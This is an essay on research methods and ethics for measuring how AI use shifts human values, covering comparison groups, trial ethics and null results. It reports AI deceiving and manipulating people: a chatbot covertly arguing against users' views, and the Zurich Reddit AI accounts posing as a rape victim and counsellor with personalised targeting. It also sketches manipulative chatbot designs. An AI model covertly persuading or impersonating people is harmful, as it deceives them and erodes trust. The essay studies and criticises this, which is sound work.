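If half of people use AI, someone with a single contact has a 50% chance of having no contact who uses it, and that chance falls as the number of contacts rises. Non-users without any contacts who use AI will therefore mostly be people who know few others, and isolated people may also have different values. In a trial, researchers can calculate each person's chance of having a treated contact and weight the results accordingly, but they can't do this outside a trial because people choose their friends.

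*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) faced this problem in a study of researchers' publications. One check removed every comparison researcher who had ever been connected to an AI-assisted writer. The estimated productivity gain from AI remained large, but the researchers left in the comparison group were probably less well connected in general, so a change in the estimate could have come from that difference rather than from less contamination.

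A similar check is to compare non-users in places with many AI users to non-users elsewhere. If the first group has changed more, spillover is one possible reason. If both have changed equally, local spillover is probably small, though both may have absorbed the same national influence. Distance from users should be measured socially as well as in kilometres, because a farmer who lives 50 kilometres from the nearest office may spend every evening in an online forum where half of the posts are AI-assisted.

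Language can be a stronger barrier. Two communities in one country may share a government and an economy but read different newspapers, and AI-written text may have become common in one language years before the other. Researchers could compare non-users in the two communities, provided that surveys from before 2022 show the communities' values changing in parallel. The barrier is weaker where people are bilingual, and machine translation can quickly fill a small language's websites with AI text.

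Researchers can also look for traces of AI in what the comparison group reads and hears, for example by counting AI-favoured words in local newspapers, school handouts and podcasts from before ChatGPT's release onwards. A sharp rise would show that the group's media are no longer free of AI. The lack of a rise wouldn't show that they are free of its influence, because a journalist can take an argument from a chatbot and write it up in their own words. The counts can also be too high or too low, because some people use the words without AI and some AI-assisted texts contain none of them. The publication study acknowledges both problems with its own markers. The word list also needs regular updating, because someone who still searched for "delve" in 2026 would wrongly conclude that AI text had become rarer.

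## The ethics of withholding or imposing exposure

Researchers could measure AI's effect on values far more precisely if they controlled who uses it, how much and for how long. But that control could harm the people in the study. Those who go without AI may lose useful help with their education, health or work, and using AI may change what the others care about in ways they never agreed to.

Withholding AI does the most harm where AI clearly helps. In the trial across 19 universities, an AI tool raised exam scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so some students in the control group probably got lower grades than they would have with it. But giving up AI can also benefit people, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, where it slightly reduced loneliness.

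Giving people AI raises a different problem, because it may change the values by which they later judge the exposure. Suppose someone who cares deeply about family tradition joins a trial and, after two years with a chatbot, cares much less about it. That person may well tell researchers that they don't regret taking part, because the values that would have made them object have weakened. Participants' contentment afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the exposure was acceptable, and their consent beforehand matters more than in most research.

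The ethics also depend on the likely size of the change. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that stealthily argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The stealthy chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD and the open conversation by 0.36 SD.

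Hidden influence may therefore be weak, at least on a single policy over two months. But people can notice an open argument and choose to ignore it, which they can't do with a hidden one. Even the small shift was about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, or 10,000 people in every million.

### Equipoise when the benefits come first

Medical researchers justify randomisation by equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better. *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea to trials that randomise whole groups, such as schools or communities. A panel of 19 people agreed on its 15 recommendations. They concern health research, but most carry over to AI.

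Equipoise, or uncertainty about which group is better off, is hard to maintain when benefits appear quickly and values drift slowly. A trial large enough to detect a 0.05 SD shift in values has 16 times the participants it needs to detect a 0.2 SD gain in exam scores. The first year's exams would probably show whether AI helps pupils learn, while detecting a shift in values might take five years. If only exam scores counted, equipoise would end after the first year and the schools still waiting for AI should get it then.

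Researchers can defend withholding AI by arguing that equipoise concerns the overall balance of benefits and harms, which remains uncertain while nobody knows how AI affects values. This argument is reasonable, but anyone could use it to justify withholding almost anything by imagining a slow harm that nobody has measured yet. Researchers who rely on it should have some evidence that the harm is plausible, and should say in advance which values they are worried about and how large a shift would matter.

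Nobody can say how many exam points would make up for a 2-point fall in independence. Experts can estimate the fall, but they have no special authority on whether it is a loss. A religious school may regard weaker attachment to tradition as serious harm, while another school may not mind it. Whether equipoise holds can therefore vary between schools. The simplest solution is to randomise only among schools and families that would accept either arm.

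Researchers can also reduce what the comparison group loses, for example by giving the waiting schools extra human tutoring. Weijer and colleagues warn that such additions can hide a real effect or make the results less relevant to ordinary conditions. In a study of values, the tutors would also influence the students' values, so the trial would compare AI with tutoring.

### Is a random order fair?

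When there isn't enough AI access for every school, a lottery gives each the same chance, whereas other methods often favour schools with energetic heads or good connections. The same argument applies to staged rollouts. If some schools have to wait anyway, choosing the order by lottery doesn't make the average wait longer.

How far the argument goes depends on why schools have to wait. Take the earlier timetable of 90 schools in three waves of 30, starting a year apart. The second wave waits one year and the third waits two, so together they wait

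30 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 90 school-years

If the programme can train staff at only 30 schools a year, all 90 school-years of waiting would have happened without a trial. If it can train staff at 45 a year, the fastest rollout involves 45 school-years of waiting, and the trial adds another 45. If it could start everywhere at once, the trial causes all 90. A fair draw shares out the delay equally, but it doesn't justify lengthening it.

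Weijer and colleagues hold that people in the control arm must not lose effective care or programmes they would have had without the trial, even if they are promised access later. Because the rule concerns programmes known to be effective, it would probably have allowed Estonia to delay AI Leap by a year in half of its schools in 2025, when the programme had no results yet. The rule would be a stronger objection now to a trial of a tool that has already raised grades elsewhere.

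Delay also harms some people more than others. A 15-year-old who waits a year gets the tool at 16, but a pupil in the final year leaves before getting it. Schools with few teachers may need it more than schools with many. Researchers can give needier schools a better chance of an early place and, because they know the odds, correct for the differences in the analysis. Waiting has advantages too. Later schools get a version that others have already tried out, and if AI changes values for the worse, the schools drawn first will have had the longest exposure.

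### Consent when a whole school or region gets AI

A person in a drug trial can refuse the pill. A pupil can't refuse the effects of AI on their school, and a region's residents can't all be expected to sign a form. Weijer and colleagues begin by asking who counts as a research participant. They include anyone who is an intended recipient of the intervention or the control condition, anyone whose surroundings the researchers directly manipulate, anyone from whom they collect data in person, and anyone about whom they obtain identifiable private information. In a school trial of AI and values, that gives:

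| Person | Participant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil whose school gets a chatbot | Yes | Intended recipient |
| Pupil whose school is still waiting | Yes | Going without may affect their interests |
| Teacher who receives AI training | Yes | Intended recipient |
| Parent who answers a values survey | Yes | Researchers collect their data |
| Neighbour whom nobody surveys | No | Any effect on them is indirect |

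The case is harder when only the teachers get AI and nobody surveys the pupils. Weijer and colleagues don't count patients as participants just because a trial trains their doctor, since the doctor still has to act in each patient's interest. By the same reasoning, the pupils would not count as participants. But a teacher's duty to pupils protects them only if the teacher notices what the AI is adding to lessons, and the trainee teachers who followed misleading AI advice did not always notice.

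Participants normally have to give informed consent. If researchers can't identify them before random assignment, they must ask for consent as soon as possible afterwards, before any intervention or data collection. An ethics committee may waive consent only if the research would be infeasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. Chatbots are now part of daily life for many people, so a committee might accept that using one is a minimal risk. But researchers who run a trial because AI may change people's values can't easily argue that this possibility is trivial.

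Participants who learn that researchers are looking for changes in their values may watch for those changes or resist them, which can bias their answers. Rather than drop consent altogether, Weijer and colleagues prefer to adjust what participants are told, for example by not telling them which arm they are in. They also suggest designs in which each arm receives something and serves as the control for the other. Half of the schools in a study could get a chatbot and the other half a music programme, with the same surveys and consent form for everyone.

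Gatekeepers such as head teachers and mayors may permit their school or town to take part if they have legitimate authority over that decision, but individuals must still consent for themselves. Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, argue for limiting gatekeepers' role because they generally lack authority over individuals' interests. In interviews for *Researchers’ perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials*, experienced researchers said they had trouble finding someone with legitimate authority to enrol a municipality or a social group. For a region, public meetings and an elected council's approval may be the best available substitute, though a majority vote still leaves the minority exposed.

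Anyone can decline a survey, and most people can decline to open a chatbot, but a pupil who does both will still sit in lessons that AI has changed. Researchers should tell people this plainly and not offer a general right to withdraw, which nobody could deliver. Asking for consent to the surveys before random assignment also prevents people from refusing because they dislike their assignment, which would bring back selection bias.

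Employees may find it especially hard to refuse consent. Weijer and colleagues recommend that managers stay out of consent discussions and never learn who refused. In an AI trial, usage logs must also be kept from the employer, who could otherwise use them to tell who declined.

### Children

The Ottawa Statement classifies children as vulnerable participants and permits trials with them if they are adequately protected. Parents usually decide for young children, and researchers should ask the children as well. Parents and children may disagree about changes in the child's values. A 15-year-old may welcome becoming more independent, while the parents regard it as the harm they feared. Neither can easily predict how the child would have turned out otherwise.

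Keeping children away from AI is not clearly the safer choice. In Eesti Elu's *Estonia Among the First to Nationally Integrate AI into Schools*, AI Leap's head, Ivo Visak, says 95% of secondary school students were already using AI, some excessively, and gives this as the reason for acting quickly. While rules on minors' data delayed the students' version, most students presumably kept using ordinary chatbots, which had fewer educational safeguards.

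That argument supports offering a guided tool to teenagers who already use an unguided one, but not giving chatbots to eight-year-olds who have never used them to study the effect on their values. For young children, researchers can study programmes that schools would have introduced anyway, or bans such as New York's, without assigning any exposure. If a trial does go ahead, a child whose parents refuse needs an equally good lesson without AI, so that the family doesn't have to choose between its objection and the child's grades.

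### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. People in each group then used slightly fewer words of the kind they were seeing less often. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations.

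When the results of Facebook's experiment appeared in a scientific journal in 2014, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the company for covertly manipulating people, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. The journal's editor published a note of concern that users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

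Facebook replied that it needed to know how its service affected people's emotions, and later admitted that it had done the study the wrong way. Its defenders could add that the company was already choosing what people saw without knowing how this affected their mood. Companies that change a chatbot's personality for everyone overnight also act without knowing this. But a company's freedom to change its product doesn't mean that users have agreed to an attempt to make them sadder.

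### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post comments there for about four months without the knowledge of anyone on the forum. The Decoder reports that they posted 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas.

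The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) lists some of the identities the AI had adopted, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second language model had guessed each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the comments could appeal to them personally. The moderators say they would have refused permission, and that the researchers switched from the value-based arguments they had proposed to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission.

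The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study. They said that they could not have run it with disclosure, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that users had asked for opposing arguments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports their reply that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Elsewhere, they argued that the work could help communities resist malicious uses of AI.

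Few outsiders agreed. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could work without that trust. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

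Before the study, the university's ethics commission called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow Reddit's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment on users* reports that this advice was not legally binding. The commission later told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The university then said it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began, which is hard to reconcile with the warning. The researchers eventually issued a fuller apology and decided not to publish.

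The team's claim that disclosure would have made the research unfeasible is only partly convincing. The election studies described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) told participants that they would be talking to AI, and still found shifts of almost 4 points out of 100 in the United States and up to 10 in Canada and Poland. Disclosure does rule out measuring how people respond to AI that they take for a person. That is a legitimate question, but the team could have asked the moderators, or recruited volunteers who agreed to some deception and learned the details afterwards.

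People on r/changemyview had agreed to hear counterarguments, but not to confide in an invented rape survivor. The harm also reached people who never read any of the comments, because everyone on the forum now had more reason to doubt who was real. Individual consent forms would not have covered that harm, so the moderators' refusal should have counted.

### Why people object to experiments

Some people may object to experimenting itself. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, each participant read one of three versions of a story about a hospital director who wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. He either prints a list of them on every doctor's badge, puts the list on posters, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better.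 On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), badges averaged 3.93, posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

In the four studies where the researchers classified people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about the policies, although nobody had asked those patients either. Healthcare workers showed the same pattern. This suggests that parents may accept a head teacher giving every pupil an untested chatbot, but object if the school gives it to a random half.

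Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, proposed a simpler explanation for people's apparent aversion to experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. Either a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert would draw objections from 30%, but 60% would object to a lottery between the two, even though none of them dislikes lotteries. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios by estimating how people would have rated whichever policy they liked less. That policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the aversion disappeared.

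Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored below even the policy each person liked less. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment best of the three. Later attempts to extend the finding to altered scenarios failed. However, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that a direct replication succeeded and that the altered scenarios changed several things at once.

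People's moral judgments and choices can also differ. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% considered an experiment the most moral option. But when a separate group knew that their choice might decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy experts. Participants could earn money from the information the experiment produced, which may have raised these figures.

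A minority of people probably dislike experiments in themselves, but researchers shouldn't assume that this is why people oppose an AI trial. Many parents dislike chatbots in school and many others would dislike their child missing out, so both groups can object to a lottery for the same reason as the people with allergies. The Facebook case can be read either way. Meyer and colleagues count it among the cases where people object to a test of something they would have tolerated as a policy, while Dietvorst and colleagues think such experiments caused outrage because they included treatment that was objectionable in itself.

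### Paying people to abstain

Paying volunteers to give up AI seems less troubling than assigning a school to wait for it, because volunteers can refuse. The payment still has to be fair. A freelancer who earns $20 an hour and saves five hours a week by using AI loses $100 a week by abstaining. The $40 a week in Zhao and colleagues' trial would not cover that loss, so the freelancer would not take part.

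Raising the payment to $150 would persuade the freelancer to take part. It would also tempt people who can't safely go without AI, such as someone who relies on a chatbot to read hospital letters, to hide this. Researchers should ask about such needs before they mention the sum, and let participants use AI in an emergency without losing money. Paying for each completed week is better than paying one large bonus at the end, because the bonus would make it expensive to quit in the last month.

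### Communities that stay unexposed

An unexposed community could become more valuable to researchers every year as other comparison groups disappear. Its members would gain little from this, and they would give up whatever benefits AI offers so that everyone else could learn how it affects people.

A community wrongs nobody by rejecting AI for its own reasons, and researchers may study it if its members agree, but they may not try to stop it from adopting AI later. Offering a poor village money for each year without chatbots, or asking a company to delay its service there, would give the researchers a stake in keeping the village isolated. If the village would otherwise have got access, this would also break the Ottawa rule against depriving a control group. The community has the right to decide whether to adopt AI, and researchers should plan for losing their comparison if it does.

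Leaders and members may disagree about using AI. Amish or Haredi members who use it against the rules could lose their standing or their children's school places if a survey exposes them. Researchers should not report AI use for groups so small that neighbours could guess who is meant, and should never give leaders individual members' answers.

A community that waits can still adopt AI next year, but one that adopts it now may not be able to undo changes in its values by giving AI up. This is a reason for caution about exposure even if the community's isolation has no research value. Waiting can also cause permanent harm, such as a missed diagnosis or a lost year of schooling, so the argument supports a short delay better than a long one. If society wants a lasting comparison population, recruiting paid volunteers from many places for a year or two at a time would be fairer than relying on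 a few communities indefinitely, though such short terms would miss slow changes in values.

### Safeguards

A trial should have an end date that researchers can't extend by themselves. If value drift takes longer to appear than the agreed wait, they can still give everyone access on time and keep comparing early starters with late ones.

People must be able to decline a survey, decline the AI tool, and withdraw data already collected. If a study needs some deception, researchers should get participants' agreement to that in advance, explain everything afterwards, and let them remove their data.

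Stopping rules need particular care because benefits and drift appear at different speeds. Researchers could agree to give the waiting schools the tool early if exam scores rise by more than 0.2 SD in the first year. They could stop the trial if people became markedly more willing to hurt others, which nearly everyone would consider harmful, and let the participating communities decide how to respond to contested changes, such as weaker attachment to tradition. Checking the data repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five checks at the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one is about 14%. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%.

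An independent committee should apply these rules, and its decisions should be binding. The Zurich commission could only advise, and no university board reviewed Facebook's experiment beforehand. Companies should need outside approval for any chatbot test on their users that aims to change attitudes or emotions. The committee should include people from the groups involved, since experts alone can't say which changes in values are acceptable.

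Weijer and colleagues ask ethics committees to consider whether and when control groups will receive an intervention that works. In an AI trial, researchers should set the date and secure the funding for this access before the trial starts, so that it doesn't depend on a grant renewal. Before providing access, they should show the waiting schools and communities the results, including any effects on values, and let them decline.

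## Interpreting a difference, or finding none

Suppose that between 2022 and 2026, scores for valuing tradition fell 4 points more among heavy AI users than among light users. AI may have caused all, some or none of that difference. If the two groups' scores had instead changed equally, AI might still have had an effect that the study was too small or too short to detect.

### Five checks on a difference

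Researchers can check a difference in this order:

1. Were the groups already diverging before AI?
2. Do people still understand the questions in the same way?
3. Did something else arrive at the same time as AI?
4. Did the shift last?
5. Does it appear in what people do?

Earlier divergence comes first because it can explain an entire difference, leaving nothing to investigate. If the future heavy users' scores had already fallen 1 point more between 2018 and 2022, a continuation of that divergence could account for 1 of the 4 points.

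Another point of the difference might come from the questionnaire. If heavy users' ratings of a fictional traditionalist whose description stayed the same fell by 1 point relative to light users' ratings, heavy users may be judging themselves by a stricter standard too.

Researchers who use a language model to score written answers can cause a similar error. If they switch to a new version that gives higher marks to chatbot-like prose, heavy users' scores may rise even though their opinions haven't changed. Rescoring every year's answers with one version keeps the scoring consistent across years.

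### Technologies and policies that spread with AI

The remaining 2 points could come from some other change that affected heavy users more. A school that introduces a chatbot may hand out laptops in the same term. If every school with the chatbot also got laptops, no analysis can separate the two effects, so researchers need some schools that got only one of them. Suppose a value score rose by these amounts in otherwise similar schools:

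| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No new laptops | 1 | 2 |
| New laptops | 4 | 5 |

Scores rose 4 points more in schools with both laptops and the chatbot than in schools with neither, but the chatbot accounts for only 1 of those points. If scores in schools with both had risen 8 points, the chatbot would have added 1 point in schools without laptops and 4 in schools with them. A single average effect would hide that difference.

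Different arrival dates can also help. If the laptops came in 2023 and the chatbot in 2025, a shift that began in 2023 can't be due to the chatbot. A shift that began in 2025 is harder to interpret, since the laptops may have taken two years to have an effect.

As with outside AI use in a trial, researchers should not adjust for changes that AI caused, such as people watching more short videos in the time a chatbot saves them. If video apps spread for unrelated reasons, they should adjust for the apps' effect. When they can't tell which happened, they can report the estimate with and without the adjustment.

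Randomisation also doesn't separate the effects of AI from the effects of everything that accompanies its use. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks said in 9% of their comments that spending less time on their devices had improved their social interactions, by giving them more free time or fewer distractions. Giving up some other app might have had part of the same effect.

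### Lasting change and behaviour

A shift can fade within minutes, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, or more slowly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites earlier research in which the influence of other people's opinions usually faded within about three days. Surveying people after only a day or two without AI may therefore be too soon. Waiting a week is safer, but a shift that lasts a week may still fade within a year.

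A change in values should also affect what people do. Someone who cares less about tradition may attend fewer religious services or family ceremonies. Behaviour is imperfect evidence, because people also attend to please their parents, but it doesn't depend on how people interpret a questionnaire.

Behavioural records can be too imprecise to confirm or contradict what people report. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations (SD) less time on AI than the one-day group. The estimated difference in time recorded in ChatGPT's logs was −0.11, but its standard error was about 0.45, so it is compatible with a large fall, no change or a rise.

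Related judgements offer a weaker check. In the Hong Kong experiment, people whom the chatbot had pushed towards stricter moral ratings also wanted harsher punishments two weeks later, but those pushed towards leniency did not want milder ones. The experimenters suggest this is because their instructions to the chatbot targeted only how immoral an act seemed. It could also mean that people had changed their ratings more than their values.

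### A different model or a different year

Even a difference that passes all five checks comes from particular models, people and years. Ibrahim and colleagues found that versions of a single model could affect people differently, so a new model may not have the same effects as the one it replaces.

People's responses can change too. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues note that people may behave differently once they learn about a psychological effect. They also point out that an effect can depend on how much influence people already experience. In a 1969 experiment they cite, passers-by copied a group looking up at an empty sky, but increasing the group from five to fifteen made little further difference. A chatbot might likewise have shifted the values of people who were new to AI in 2023 but have little effect on those who already read AI-written text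 all day.

Researchers can separate changes in models from changes in people by storing an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) and including it in every new trial. Suppose this model shifted a score by 3 points in 2024, and a newer model shifts the score by 1 point in 2027. If the old model still shifts it by 3 points, the newer model has less influence. If the old model now shifts it by only 1 point, people or their circumstances have changed.

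### What a null result rules out

Zhao and colleagues' trial had 306 people in the 14-day group and 319 in the one-day group. If a trial of that size measured a value only once, at the end, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1/306 + 1/319) ≈ 0.08 SD

An effect must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.22 SD, for such a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only 500 people completed the final survey, which raises that minimum to 0.25 SD. Even if nobody had dropped out, the trial would miss a true effect of 0.1 SD about three times in four.

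Zhao and colleagues detected a 0.10 SD fall in loneliness because surveying people before the trial and four times during it reduced the noise. Their estimate for emotional state two weeks afterwards was less precise, an improvement of 0.076 SD (p = .29), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. Over many repeated studies, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, but it also includes a benefit larger than the 0.16 SD fall in loneliness at the same follow-up, so the result doesn't show that giving up AI had no effect on emotional state.

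To show that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to decide how large an effect would matter. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the example of a school district that wouldn't pay for a reading app unless it raised scores by at least 0.2 SD. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the effect counts as negligible if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

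For values, researchers might set the limit at 0.1 SD. These four invented results would then have different meanings:

| Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 | −0.11 to 0.21 | Inconclusive |
| 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Negligible |
| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.09 | Real, but negligible |
| 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.35 | Real, and large enough to matter |

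Under an ordinary significance test, the first two results would both count as "no effect", although only the second is evidence that any effect is small. Such evidence requires a large sample. Even if the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 1,710 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.1 SD.

Researchers should choose the limit before they see the data, or they can pick one that their interval happens to fit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on language models that grade text, reports limits calculated from its own data, but uses them only to bound how large an effect could be, not to declare two conditions equivalent. By that standard, Zhao and colleagues' data rule out an effect on emotional state much above 0.2 SD but don't show that the effect is negligible.

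Null results may also be missing from the literature. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology articles in which 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of articles that journals had accepted before the results were known. If studies of AI and values follow the same pattern, a reader of published work will see too many differences.

### Whether small shifts accumulate

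A yearly limit of 0.1 SD may be too high if shifts add up. If AI moves people by 0.03 SD a year and the shifts don't fade, the total after ten years will be 0.3 SD. Suppose 10% of people initially score high enough that they would, for example, put their own success before their family. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of 0.3 SD would raise that share to about 16%.

The total depends on how much of the shift lasts. If s is the amount that AI adds each year and r is the share of earlier shifts that remains a year later, the total after n years is

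s × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

When nothing fades, r is 1 and the total is simply s × n. With s at 0.03 SD:

| Share remaining each year | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A one-year trial can't distinguish these cases, because the effect after one year is the same in all of them.

Psychologists disagree about which case is typical. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 SD between two equal groups, can have important consequences in the "not-very-long run". Anvari and colleagues reply that researchers who expect an effect to grow must also consider what could counteract it. People may get used to a chatbot's style of argument, resist it, or return to a stable set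 point. A small effect on one person can also spread to friends. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* uses a statistical illustration to show that long-run effects can be smaller than short-run ones even when nobody gets used to the influence or resists it.

The sceptics are right that a claim of growth needs evidence, but a null result after one year isn't evidence that the difference won't grow. A longer trial could test this, and may need fewer people. Detecting a difference of 0.03 SD after one year takes about 17,400 people per arm. If each year adds another 0.03 SD and none of it fades, the difference after four years is 0.12 SD, which takes about 1,090 people per arm to detect. Surveying participants every year would show whether the difference is growing steadily, levelling off or shrinking.

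### Legitimate revision and manipulation

If AI did cause a lasting change, the change could still be an improvement. For example, after a chatbot accurately explains the research, someone may stop believing that hitting children teaches them respect. Their values would then differ from those of less-exposed people because they had learned something.

The comparison population is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard of correctness. In Jensen and Oster's study, villages without cable television showed how attitudes would have changed without it. Women in villages that got cable came to accept fewer reasons for a husband to beat his wife, and few readers would conclude that they should have kept their earlier views. Relatives, preachers, newspapers and advertisers have also influenced the values of less-exposed people, and some of them may have misled them.

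Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons that they can assess for themselves. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, describes several accounts:

- Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This fits an autocomplete tool that quietly favours one side of an issue. It doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips, which are usually obvious to their targets.
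- Others treat manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus. A chatbot that exaggerated a danger to frighten people would qualify. Nagging again seems to be left out.
- A third group of philosophers counts pressure that falls short of coercion, which does cover nagging. A companion app that made users feel guilty for logging off would be an example.
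- Michael Klenk's account turns on negligence. A manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons to change.

Klenk's negligence account of manipulation may suit AI best, because a company can train a chatbot to keep people talking without intending to change anyone's values. Under accounts that require an intention to mislead, this wouldn't count as manipulation. But Klenk's account also covers much ordinary advertising, so it may be broader than many people would accept.

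Researchers also cannot call every appeal to emotion manipulative. A vivid picture of what smoking does to lungs may move people without telling them anything new, and asking someone to imagine being in another person's place is a normal part of moral argument. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies both that a sharp line separates manipulation from other influence and that manipulation is typically bad.

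Research on AI uses similar distinctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, has criteria for distorted value judgements that include confident moral verdicts a user adopts uncritically. Both descriptions rely on knowing which values are authentically a person's own. A survey of less-exposed people can't show this, because it measures what other people value.

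According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Researchers could partly test whether a chatbot persuades people this way by randomly assigning them to discuss an issue with it, to read a fact-checked leaflet with the same arguments, or to do neither. If the chatbot shifts a score by 5 points and the leaflet shifts it by 4, most of the chatbot's effect could come from information and arguments that people can examine. If the leaflet shifts the score by only 1 point, the conversation itself matters more, perhaps because the chatbot flattered people or because it answered their questions well.

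Researchers could then show people in the chatbot group any errors or omissions in what the chatbot had told them. If the shift disappears, it probably depended on those errors or omissions. If it remains, people may have had other good reasons to change, or a false impression may have survived the correction. These tests can identify how an influence worked, but not whether the new values are better, which is a moral question.

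### When a trial, regions and non-users disagree

Suppose three studies examine how much people value tradition.

- A trial gives AI to a random 1,000 of 2,000 non-users for a year. The two halves change equally, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.09 SD.
- Over four years, scores fall 0.20 SD more in regions where 60% of people use AI than in regions where 30% do.
- In both kinds of region, scores fall 0.40 SD more among users than among people who never use AI.

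Averaging these results would be a mistake because they measure different things. Only the trial isolates the effect of people's own use, and it covers just one year.

The results can all be correct. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (Cunningham, 2023) discusses a similar puzzle about the media. Good experiments usually find that exposure to media or to other people's attitudes has little effect, yet attitudes differ enormously between societies. Cunningham argues that each experiment changes only a tiny part of what influences a person, while societies differ in many such influences, whose effects can last for decades. By this reasoning, a year with a chatbot could have no detectable effect even if widespread AI use slowly changes the values of everyone in a region.

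That shows that AI could explain the regional difference, not that it does. Some arithmetic narrows the possibilities. High-use regions have 30 percentage points more users, and users' scores fell by 0.40 SD more, so the mix of people alone produces a regional difference of

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 SD

whatever caused the gap between users and non-users. The other 0.08 SD appears among users and non-users alike. The trial also limits what direct use could have done. If its effect builds up at a constant pace, and existing users respond as the trial's participants did, four years of use lowered scores by at most about 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 SD. The main explanations are then:

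| Explanation | What it could account for | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own AI use changed users | Up to 0.36 of the 0.40 SD gap | Continuing the trial for four years |
| Users' values were already changing faster | All of the 0.40 SD gap | Surveys of the same people from before 2022 |
| AI changed everyone in high-use regions | The other 0.08 SD | Offering AI to many residents in some randomly chosen towns and few in others |
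| Something else changed those regions | The other 0.08 SD | Regions that had the other change but few AI users |

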